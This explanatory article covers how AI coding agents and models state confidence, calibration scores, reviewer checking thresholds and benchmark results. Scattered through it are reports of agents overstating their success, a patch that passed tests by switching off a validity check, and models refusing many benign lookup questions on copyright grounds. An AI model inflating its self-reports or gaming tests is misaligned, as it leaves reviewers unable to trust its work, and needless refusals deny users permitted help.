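# How AI Proposals Can State Their Uncertainty So That Reviewers Can Act on It

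## What a stated confidence claims and how it is scored

AI systems now produce many answers, plans, software changes and computer actions that someone else has to approve. Each of these is a proposal, and the person or second AI model that accepts, checks or rejects it is the reviewer. Most reviewers can't check every proposal with equal care, so they rely on stated confidence, which is any expression, in words or numbers, of how likely a proposal is to be right. For example, a coding agent (an AI model that edits a codebase and runs commands on its own) might submit a patch with the words "this very likely fixes the bug".

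A stated confidence tells a reviewer less than it seems to, because both the probability and the outcome it refers to can be unclear. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a numerical range for "very likely", but coding agents have no such convention, so the reviewer has to guess the number. Even with an exact number, the reviewer may not know which outcome it refers to. "Fixes the bug" could mean that the patch passes a set of hidden tests, that the reported fault is gone, or that the fault is gone and nothing else has broken. One patch can have quite different chances of each.

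### Which event the probability is about

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, counts a patch as correct when it passes certain tests. At least one is a "fail-to-pass" test, which fails on the buggy code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Most tasks also have "pass-to-pass" tests, which check that working features still work. But the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. When Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the developers' tests in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. A wrong patch can also get through when no test covers the behaviour it breaks. In one task, the mathematics library SymPy raised a false error about imaginary coordinates, and the agent's patch switched the check off in the affected mode. The patch passed the benchmark's tests,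 but the program would now accept coordinates that really were imaginary. The researchers' test-writing tool exposed the mistake by producing a test that used such coordinates.

A larger gap appears in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the work of a non-profit that evaluates AI models ("PR" is short for pull request, a patch put up for approval). Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed AI-written patches as they would in real life. They would have turned away roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. Some of the rejected patches did not resolve the issue, some broke other code, and some were just badly written. On those figures, an agent that rightly gave its patch a 90% chance of passing the tests would owe the maintainer a number nearer 45%. (The agents date from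 mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.)

*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores two of these events separately, using one test for whether the target bug is gone and another for whether nearby features still work. The best agent, Grok 4.6 running in the Cursor coding tool, passed the first kind of test on 59.0% of 200 tasks and the second kind on all of them. It could honestly have claimed near certainty that nearby features would still work, but only about 60% confidence that the bug was fixed. The agents had to find the bug themselves, which is most of the difficulty. When given a full description of the bug, the five retested agents passed about 96% of tasks. The gap between the two probabilities therefore varies with the task, and a reviewer cannot apply a standard discount. The agent has to state which event each probability refers to, for instance "85%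 that the reported fault no longer occurs, 97% that the existing tests still pass".

### From internal signal to decision

Naming the event fixes what the probability is about. The probability still has to travel from the model to the reviewer's choice, and it passes through four stages on the way:

internal signal → statement → reader's interpretation → decision

The internal signal is any evidence of uncertainty in the model's token probabilities (the chance it assigns to each next piece of text) or in its activations (the numbers it computes along the way). The reviewer does not normally see this signal. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) gives a toy example in which the model assigns its chosen answer a probability of 0.46, and a person who reads its explanation ends up 95% sure that the answer is right.

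The internal signal behind a model's stated confidence may hold little information about whether its answer is correct. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, conjecture that models may be unable to separate their true answers cleanly from their false ones. If so, no statement based on that signal can mark every error. They argue that honest hedging still helps, because it keeps the correct answers available and makes the wrong ones less harmful.

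A model can also have a usable internal signal of its uncertainty and still state a confidence that doesn't match it. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short stories such as one in which a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one. The model was then asked whether the pencil was in the blue box, which the story leaves uncertain. It was wrongly certain in 14% of such cases when it completed a sentence in words ("it is" or "it might be"), in 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Artificially strengthening the internal features that drive words like "might" corrected 32 of 34 errors in the wording format but only 1 of 241 in the numerical format. The percentages will not carry over to larger systems, because the experiment used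 one small model with its reasoning mode off and counted any rating below 5 as uncertain. It does show that the same model, given the same facts, can express uncertainty in one answer format and false certainty in another.

Reviewers can also misjudge how much to trust an answer. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the added length did not make it more accurate. A reviewer who interprets the stated confidence correctly can still make a bad decision, because whether 80% is enough depends on how much harm a wrong patch would do and how much effort it takes to check.

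### The forms confidence takes

Token probability is the only form that exists whether or not anyone asks for it. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities is tiny for long outputs, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, to compare outputs of different lengths. With or without the root, the measure is awkward for a patch because it is based on the probability of that exact text, and many different texts would fix the same bug.

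Verbalized confidence is a numerical probability, such as "80%", that the model writes out, usually because someone asked for it. A probability word ("likely", "almost certain") conveys a probability without a number. A hedge, such as "if I recall correctly" or "this should work", is vaguer still. Hedges can be compared across proposals only after someone maps them to numbers, using human ratings or a second model as judge. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that confidence expressed in text may reflect a communication style the model learned in training rather than what it knows.

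Readers infer a level of confidence even when a patch arrives without a stated one. In the sample items printed in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated the confidence of an unhedged sentence about where two people first met at 70 to 85 out of 100, and that of a sentence beginning "I would say" at 55 to 70. Two sentences and five raters are weak evidence, but the direction is plausible, and it means that an agent that leaves out its doubts has in effect stated a fairly high confidence.

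Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse. Anyone who claims that a model "knows what it knows" therefore needs to specify which form of confidence they mean.

### Calibration, discrimination and three scores

Stated confidence can be judged on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. It is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the proposals given 80% confidence turn out right. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right proposals from wrong ones. Three scores cover most of the literature. In the invented example used here to show how each works, an agent submits ten patches and states its confidence that each will pass the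 hidden tests. The outcome y is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails.

| Patch | Stated confidence p | Outcome y | (p − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8100 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.6400 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.6400 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.1600 |

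Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the proposals into groups by confidence, often called bins, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of proposals in group b, N the total, acc_b the share of the group that is right and conf_b its average confidence. With one group for each stated value, the gaps in the table are 0.05, 0.40, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.40. Each group holds a fifth of the patches, so the ECE is 0.39, where zero would be perfect calibration. ECE doesn't show whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident overall, but the averages do. Its mean confidence is 75% and half its patches pass, so it is overconfident by 25 points.

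The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The last column of the table adds up to 2.605, so the agent's average score over the ten patches is 0.26. We can compare this with a forecaster who always states the base rate, the share of all proposals that are right. If the base rate is r, that forecaster scores r(1 − r). *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) gives the example of a place where it rains on 10% of days, so that a forecast of 10% every day scores 0.09. Half of the ten patches were right, so the base-rate forecaster scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which means our agent did slightly worse than someone who wrote "50%" on every patch without reading any of them.

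AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right proposal got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(p of a right proposal > p of a wrong proposal) + ½ Pr(tie)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five right and five wrong patches make 25 pairs of one right and one wrong patch. The right patch has the higher confidence in 18 pairs and the lower in 6, and the one tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 18.5/25 = 0.74. The agent's confidences are badly inflated, but their order is useful. A reviewer who checks the patches with the lowest confidence first finds four failures in the first six, while picking six at random would find three on average.

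### The agent that always reports 35%

Suppose an agent attaches "35%" to every patch and is right 35% of the time. All its patches fall into one group, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero and it is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because every pair is a tie. A reviewer with time to check twenty patches out of a hundred learns that about 65 of the hundred are bad, but not which ones. Yona and colleagues note that a model that adds the same hedge to every answer leaves its reader with the same problem. The 35% figure can still help the reviewer decide whether to trust the batch as a whole. It would also be an improvement on practice. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of its tasks but estimated its chance of success at 73% on average.

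Real systems come close to this. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compares ways of estimating whether a coding agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B has succeeded. On Python tasks, where the agent succeeds 51% of the time, an estimate from corrected token probabilities has an ECE of 0.021 and an AUROC of 0.555. An estimate from the model's internal representations has a slightly worse ECE, 0.028, but a higher AUROC, 0.711. A reviewer who compared them on ECE alone would choose the first, which is barely better than chance at telling successful runs from failed ones.

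Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination deserves priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment because it depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can inflate them all by the same amount and keep the same score. Yona and colleagues want evaluations to put discrimination first. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 answers 25% of questions wrongly. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it must also withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they find in the literature on factual questions, it must still withhold about 28%. A reviewer deciding which patches to check first needs only a good ranking, but deciding whether a particular patch is safe to merge unchecked also requires calibration, so that the stated confidence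 matches the chance that the patch is correct.

### Why the groups matter, and what makes a score proper

The ECE of 0.39 in the worked example came from grouping the patches by exact confidence value. If all eight patches above 50% are put into one group, the ECE falls to 0.25, though no confidence or outcome has changed. The agent was too sure at 80% and not sure enough at 70%, and in a wide group those errors cancel. Narrow groups can show a gap even when the agent is well calibrated. A group of two patches can only be 0%, 50% or 100% right, so it will show a gap at 70% even if the agent is right 70% of the time in the long run. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for a squared version of the measure, the grouped estimate is statistically biased, and that the bias fades only if the number of groups grows more slowly than the number of proposals.

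Published results show the same effect. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, scored one set of confidence reports from GPT-5.2 in two ways and got an ECE of 0.082 with ten groups of equal width and 0.051 with ten groups of equal size. Language models are especially prone to this because they favour a few round numbers. The six main models in that study used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values, so a small shift in one boundary can move a large share of the reports. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the ECE of one set of confidences ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 under five grouping rules, but the ranking of the three methods tested stayed the same. ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers group confidences in the same way.

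The Brier score needs no groups, and it has a further advantage: it is a proper scoring rule, a scoring formula under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. Suppose a patch has a true chance q of passing and the agent reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, so the agent gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score when p = q. With a true chance of 35%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.23 and a report of 73% has 0.37. If the score were instead the distance between p and y, the expected value at q = 0.35 would be 0.35 + 0.30p, and the agent would do best by reporting 0%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure because it rewards honest reports. However, the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination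 in one number, so a poor score does not show which is at fault.

Poor calibration has a simple remedy called recalibration, which uses past outcomes to fit a correction that converts a system's stated confidence into a more accurate probability. Platt scaling, the method that *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) builds on, does this by fitting a logistic regression from scores to right-or-wrong outcomes. Taking 25 points off every confidence in the table lowers the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.20 and leaves the AUROC at 0.74, though the improvement is probably overstated because the correction is scored on the same outcomes it uses. If the original confidence carries no signal about correctness, Platt scaling moves every value towards the base rate and the ECE drops to nearly zero, an effect that *Calibration and Correctness of Language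 Models for Code* (2024) calls "bucket collapse". The reviewer then sees nearly the same confidence for every proposal, as with the agent that always reports 35%.

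## The cost calculation that tells a reviewer when to check

Whether a reviewer should merge a patch that has a well-calibrated 90% chance of being right depends on how much harm a wrong patch would do, how much good a right one would do, and how much work a check takes. With rough numbers for these, the reviewer can quickly calculate the confidence levels at which a check is worth the work.

### Two thresholds

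Let p be the chance that the proposal is right, G the gain from accepting a right one, L the loss from accepting a wrong one, and c the cost of a check. Assume for now that a check always shows whether the proposal is right.

| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Reject | 0 |
| Accept unchecked | pG − (1 − p)L |
| Check, then accept only if right | pG − c |

Checking is better than rejecting when pG > c, which means p > c/G. It is better than accepting unchecked when c is less than the expected loss it prevents, (1 − p)L, which means p < 1 − c/L. The reviewer should therefore reject when p is below c/G, accept unchecked when p is above 1 − c/L, and check in between.

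Suppose a check costs 1 unit, a right patch is worth 5 and a wrong one costs 20. The thresholds are then 0.20 and 0.95. A patch with a 90% chance of being right is still worth checking, because accepting it unchecked has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, twice the cost of a check.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives the same rule for readers of research papers, using the author's reputation as p. In his model the cost of a check is the value of the reader's attention in its best other use, so it rises as AI makes papers easier to write and readers have more of them to choose from. In code review, similarly, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, warn that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can thoroughly oversee. If the cost of a check in the example rises from 1 to 3, the thresholds move to 0.60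 and 0.85. At a cost of 4, which is GL/(G + L), they meet at 0.80 and the reviewer stops checking. An overloaded reviewer who follows the rule therefore accepts and discards more patches without reading them.

### Where the rule comes from

The upper threshold goes back to a rule by Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters and asked when such a machine should decline to name one. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates his threshold to a ratio of costs:

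(cost of declining − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

If the costs are 1 for declining, 0 for a correct answer and 20 for an error, the machine declines whenever its chance of error exceeds 1/20, or 5%. Statisticians call this the reject option, which is a confusing name here because declining corresponds to checking a proposal, not rejecting it. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same threshold to language models that can either act on a prediction or hand the decision to a person.

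Medicine has long used both thresholds. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer advised physicians to withhold treatment below one probability of disease, treat without further tests above another, and test in between. Their reasoning fits value-of-information theory, which values information by how much it improves a decision. *The Value of Information in War* credits the theory to Ronald Howard in 1966. Without a check, the reviewer in the example would accept patches with p above 80% and reject the rest. A perfect check is worth (1 − p)L above 80%, where it prevents losses, and pG below 80%, where it keeps good patches from being rejected. Its value peaks at 4 units when p is 80% and falls to 0.6 at 97%. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace this kind of calculation to 1884, when Charles Peirce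 used it to value tornado forecasts.

### Checks that miss errors

Few real checks always find the truth. METR's maintainers would have turned away about half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Suppose a check finds only a share d of the errors but never fails a right proposal. Its payoff becomes pG − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c, and the thresholds become:

accept unchecked above 1 − c/(dL)

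reject unchecked below [c + (1 − d)L] / [G + (1 − d)L]

| Check | Reject below | Accept unchecked above |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every error, costs 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Finds every error, costs 3 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Finds half the errors, costs 1 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Finds half the errors and fails one right patch in ten, costs 1 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The last row uses the more general formulas in Böttcher and Felder. With a check that finds half the errors, the lower threshold moves much further than the upper one, because a bad patch that survives the check still costs 20. At 60% confidence, a perfect check is well worth running, but with this weaker check the reviewer should reject the patch without checking it. A check that finds less than a quarter of the errors is not worth its cost of 1 unit at any level of confidence.

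Sometimes checking means handing the task to a stronger model, which can also be wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives the threshold for that case. If the stronger model is right with probability q, the weaker model should keep its finished answer when p is above q − c/L. With the costs used here and a stronger model that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.85.

Confidence can determine how long a reviewer checks a draft as well as whether to check it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a model from search theory in which a reviewer who has not yet found an existing error has the same chance of finding it in each additional minute. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it leads to a loss of 600 minutes, the best plan is to spend about 12 minutes on a draft with 90% confidence of being correct and less than one minute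 on a draft with 99%.

### What a misread confidence costs

Suppose a patch has a 97% chance of being right, but a vague hedge leads the reviewer to read it as 70%. The reviewer spends 1 unit on the perfect check to avoid an expected loss of 0.6, and ends up 0.4 worse off than if they had accepted the patch unchecked. Suppose instead that the reviewer believes the chance is 96% when the true chance is 35%. Accepting the patch has an expected payoff of 0.35 × 5 − 0.65 × 20 = −11.25, while checking it would have given 0.35 × 5 − 1 = 0.75. This mistake loses 12 units, thirty times as much as the first.

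When the choice is between accepting and checking, the cost of the wrong choice is L times the distance between the true probability and the accept threshold:

20 × (0.97 − 0.95) = 0.4

20 × (0.95 − 0.35) = 12

A probability can exceed a threshold of 0.95 by at most 0.05, so a needless check can never waste more than 1 unit. The probability can fall much further below the threshold, so skipping a needed check can lose far more. Lijo's search model has the same asymmetry. Underestimating the error rate by a factor of ten carries a penalty of 6.7 times the average time to find an error, compared with 1.4 times for overestimating it by the same factor.

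Lijo also tested the prediction on an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked one-page financial briefs, some of which contained a planted wrong figure. Its instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 600, which puts the accept threshold at 95.5%. When told the true error rate, the reviewer mostly followed the rule. It checked nothing in three quarters of cases at a 2% error rate, and checked every line at 10% and above. But when the true rate was 30% and the reviewer was told 3%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. By the instructions' figures, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 to missed errors. Because the study used one model, planted the errors and supplied the time values, it is better evidence about the arithmetic than about how people behave.

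Underconfidence becomes the costlier mistake when checking is expensive compared with the harm of accepting a wrong proposal. If L stays at 20 but a check costs 12 and a right proposal is worth 100, checking is best when the probability that the proposal is right is between 0.12 and 0.40. Believing 96% when the truth is 35% then costs only 1 unit, while reading a true 97% as 35% wastes 11.4. Underconfidence is also costly when it leads the reviewer to reject a good proposal outright. In the original example, rejecting a patch that is 97% likely to be right forgoes 4.25 units. Even unnecessary checks, the smaller mistake in that example, cost more in total than wrongly skipped checks if reviewers make them more than thirty times as often.

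A misstated probability does no harm if it leaves the reviewer's decision unchanged. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average and actually succeeded 35% of the time, but with the costs in the example, a reviewer should check at either probability. But DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias raises the expected cost over a spread of cases, because it pushes some of them across the threshold. So a reviewer should see a track record before accepting a stated 96%. By the rule Lijo uses, 59 audited proposals with no errors are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%.

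However, calibration alone does not save much checking. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) proves that the best policy for a calibrated score has two thresholds, and that its value depends on how often the score is near 0 or 1. If 35 of 100 patches are right and the agent gives each a 35% chance of being right, the reviewer checks them all and gains 35 × 5 − 100 = 75 units. If the agent can instead give half the patches 10% and the other half 60%, the reviewer rejects the first half and checks the second, gaining 30 × 5 − 50 = 100 units.

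### When a word is too broad

The reviewer only needs to know which side of a threshold a proposal falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a threshold of 0.8, where 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A probability word therefore works as well as a number if its whole range lies between two thresholds. The reviewer in the example would check a proposal described with a phrase that means 33–66%, and replacing the phrase with "52%" would not change that decision.

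A range causes problems when it contains a threshold. The IPCC's "likely" covers 66–100% and its "very likely" 90–100%, so both contain the accept threshold of 0.95. The cautious choice for a "likely" patch is to check it, because accepting could cost up to 5.8 units more than checking, while an unnecessary check wastes at most 1. The reviewer then checks every "likely" patch, including those the agent had good reason to think 99% safe. "Very likely" gives no guidance, because either choice could cost at most 1 unit more than the other and the middle of the range is exactly 95%. "Very likely" would be precise enough for a patch that is easy to undo. If a wrong patch costs only 5 units, the accept threshold falls to 0.80 and the reviewer can accept every "very likely" patch.

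### Confidence across many steps

An agent's plan may have ten steps that must all be right. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole plan's chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A reviewer who approves the steps one at a time because each looks safe can therefore approve a plan that needs checking. For the whole plan to have a 95% chance of being right, each step would need a chance of about 99.5%.

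Errors in a plan are rarely independent, so a reviewer who is told only that each of ten steps is 95% likely to be right cannot work out how likely the whole plan is to be right. If the only danger is that the agent has misunderstood the task, all ten steps fail together and the whole plan is 95% likely to be right. If no two errors ever occur together, the figure is 50%. If there is a 3% chance that a misunderstanding spoils every step, and independent slips bring each step's total risk to 5%, the figure is about 79%. The agent can avoid the problem by stating a probability for the whole plan, or by giving each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps were right. The reviewer can multiply those step probabilities together, as with token probabilities.

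A second opinion is less useful when it shares the first one's blind spots. If a check finds half the errors, running it twice will find three quarters of them if the runs miss errors independently, but still only half if both runs miss the same ones. Kuhle applies similar reasoning to AI summaries that report the majority view of a literature. If carefully written papers are right 80% of the time, the summary becomes no more reliable than a single AI model once more than 37.5% of papers copy that model's answer. He cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. A reviewer should therefore hesitate to count a second model's approval as independent evidence.

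### When to say how solid the evidence is

The IPCC rates the strength of its evidence separately from the probability of a finding, and an AI system could do the same. Whether this would help a reviewer is less obvious than it sounds. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, argues that for a single event, with no further information to come, consistency requires using the mean of the possible probabilities. A firm 60% and a 60% that might really be anything from 30% to 90% then lead to the same choice. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* goes further and argues that describing such second-order uncertainty often has no value for the decision at all. (Many people do prefer known odds to unknown ones with the same average, and a reviewer with that preference will want to hear the difference.)

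The second statement matters when the reviewer can act on it. Suppose two patches are both at 60%, and the only general check finds half the errors. Under the rule, the reviewer rejects both. But if the doubt about one patch is whether a certain library is installed on the server, a command costing 0.1 units will settle it. Running the command gives an expected payoff of 0.6 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.9, compared with zero for rejection. Adding "running this command will settle it" to the 60% therefore changes the reviewer's decision from rejecting the patch to running the command. "The evidence is weak" would be a poor second statement here because it doesn't identify what to check. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison to decide when an agent should ask its user a question. Across four kinds of task, its method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

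The strength of the evidence also matters when the reviewer will see more work from the same agent. Suppose one agent's patches have been right 24 times out of 25 and another's 960 times out of 1,000, so both have a 96% success rate. After one more failure, the first agent's rate falls to 92% and the reviewer should start checking its patches, while the second's stays just above 95.9%. Howard makes a similar point about nuclear power, noting that one plant's failure can significantly raise the probability assigned to the failure of another in the same group.

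### Reviewers who do not know their costs

One objection is that reviewers rarely know G, L or c. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju concede that their model assumes fixed and known costs. Medical researchers have had decades to work on this problem, yet *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to determine the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

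The objection is weaker than it seems, because the rule needs only ratios, and rough ones are often enough. If checks are always right, a patch with a 60% chance of being correct is worth checking when an error would cost more than 2.5 times as much as a check and a correct patch is worth more than 1.7 times as much. Precision matters only near a threshold, and there the reviewer can ask whether an error would cost less than the break-even amount. A patch at 96% is worth accepting unchecked if an error would cost less than 25 checks, and one at 99% if it would cost less than 100. Many maintainers who could not put a figure on L could answer that. Lijo recommends reporting such a break-even figure whenever a tool saves time but lets more errors through. In one experiment he reanalyses, consultants who used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly finished 11.5 minutes sooner but were wrong 24.5 percentage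 points more often, so the help was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right.

Organisations can also set a tolerated error rate instead of a price. *The Checking Problem* (2026) fits a confidence threshold on half of a set of pilot cases, aiming for at most 1% of errors left in the output, and then tests it on the other half. This is easier to administer, but it still involves weighing errors against checks, since someone who refuses to accept any proposal with more than a 1% chance of being wrong treats an error as at least as bad as 100 checks.

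Leaving the judgement to the agent is riskier. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate their prediction was likely to be, then let them act or escalate. The accuracy at which a model became more likely to act than to escalate ranged from 53% to above 100%, and neither size nor model family predicted it. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error cost four times as much as escalating raised the share of its decisions that were right for those costs only from 62% to 64%. The share reached 79% only when the model could also reason at length. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' scores on hard questions fell sharply below zero as the penalty for wrong answers rose, although they could have declined to answer without penalty. An agent that writes "safe to merge" has therefore applied its own threshold, which the reviewer can't see. If it writes "93% likely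 to pass the existing tests" instead, the reviewer can apply a different threshold.

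## Benchmark tests of the confidence models state

The cost calculation helps a reviewer only if claims stated with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The easiest way to check is to ask a model questions with known answers, have it state the probability that each of its answers is right, and mark the answers against a key. A few hundred questions give enough pairs of probability and outcome to compute a Brier score, an ECE or an AUROC. Each probability clearly refers to whether the answer matches the key. The test uses only the model's text, so outsiders can run it on commercial systems that hide their token probabilities.

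### The early experiments

The method dates from 2022, and the models of that period are long obsolete. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked a model whether its own answer was true and measured the probability it gave to the word "True". Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, introduced verbalized confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues summarize both papers as showing that models can express calibrated confidence when the prompt is right.

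Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested chat models, which companies train on human ratings of their answers. The confidence these models stated could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, but it was still too high when the prompt simply asked for a number. Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, compared several ways of asking for confidence and of combining repeated answers. The models were often overconfident, but more capable ones were less so, which suggested that the problem might fade as models improved.

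### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant et al., July 2026) tests 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories. The questions are private to keep them out of training data. Spatial questions ask, for instance, where a marble is after someone drops it into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Mathematics questions need several exact steps. Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known book. Unknowable questions ask for facts such as the colour of one street kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered the whole set three times, giving a letter for its answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 for its confidence.

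Every question has four options. A model that picks at random and honestly writes 25% is right a quarter of the time, so its expected Brier score is

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1406 + 0.0469 = 0.1875

The table sets each model's score beside that of the base-rate forecaster, worked out here from the published accuracies.

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | Brier score from always stating that accuracy |
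|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.190 |
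| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.247 |

Five models scored worse than the random guesser, which has an advantage on this score because its answers are predictably bad. A model that is right 60% of the time and always writes 60% scores 0.24, worse than the guesser, though any reviewer would prefer its answers. The last column is a fairer test of the stated confidences. By that measure, the confidences from Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash added some information, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro added none. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done better by stating the same confidence for every answer. Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models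 in the test, wrote either about 25% or above 80% for nearly every answer, and these numbers had little relation to whether the answer was right.

The two leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 0.103, but more of Gemini's score came from being right more often. Its stated confidences improved on using the same confidence for every answer by a little over a quarter, compared with more than two fifths for Claude and about half for the human tester.

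Three rows show GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning before the answer. Moving from low to standard effort lowered the score from 0.141 to 0.117, but high effort gave 0.121. The difference between standard and high is smaller than the variation between runs, so reasoning beyond standard effort probably didn't affect calibration. Size had a more consistent effect, with the larger model scoring better in each generation.

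On unknowable questions, the models tended to write 25% but were right far more often than that, presumably because some kiosk colours are more likely than others. They may have chosen 25% partly because the prompt explains that 25 means a random guess among the four options, which gives a model that doesn't know the answer a number to copy. This underconfidence would matter little to a reviewer when checking an answer is much less trouble than dealing with an error.

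Some of the scores reflect company policy as well as calibration. The OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models refused to answer many word-lookup questions, mostly on copyright grounds, and the benchmark counts a refusal as a random answer at 25%. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions.

The human score comes from a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so it is weak evidence of how people in general would do. One author wrote all the questions, which are short and in English, and outsiders cannot inspect them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

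### The same model on other questions

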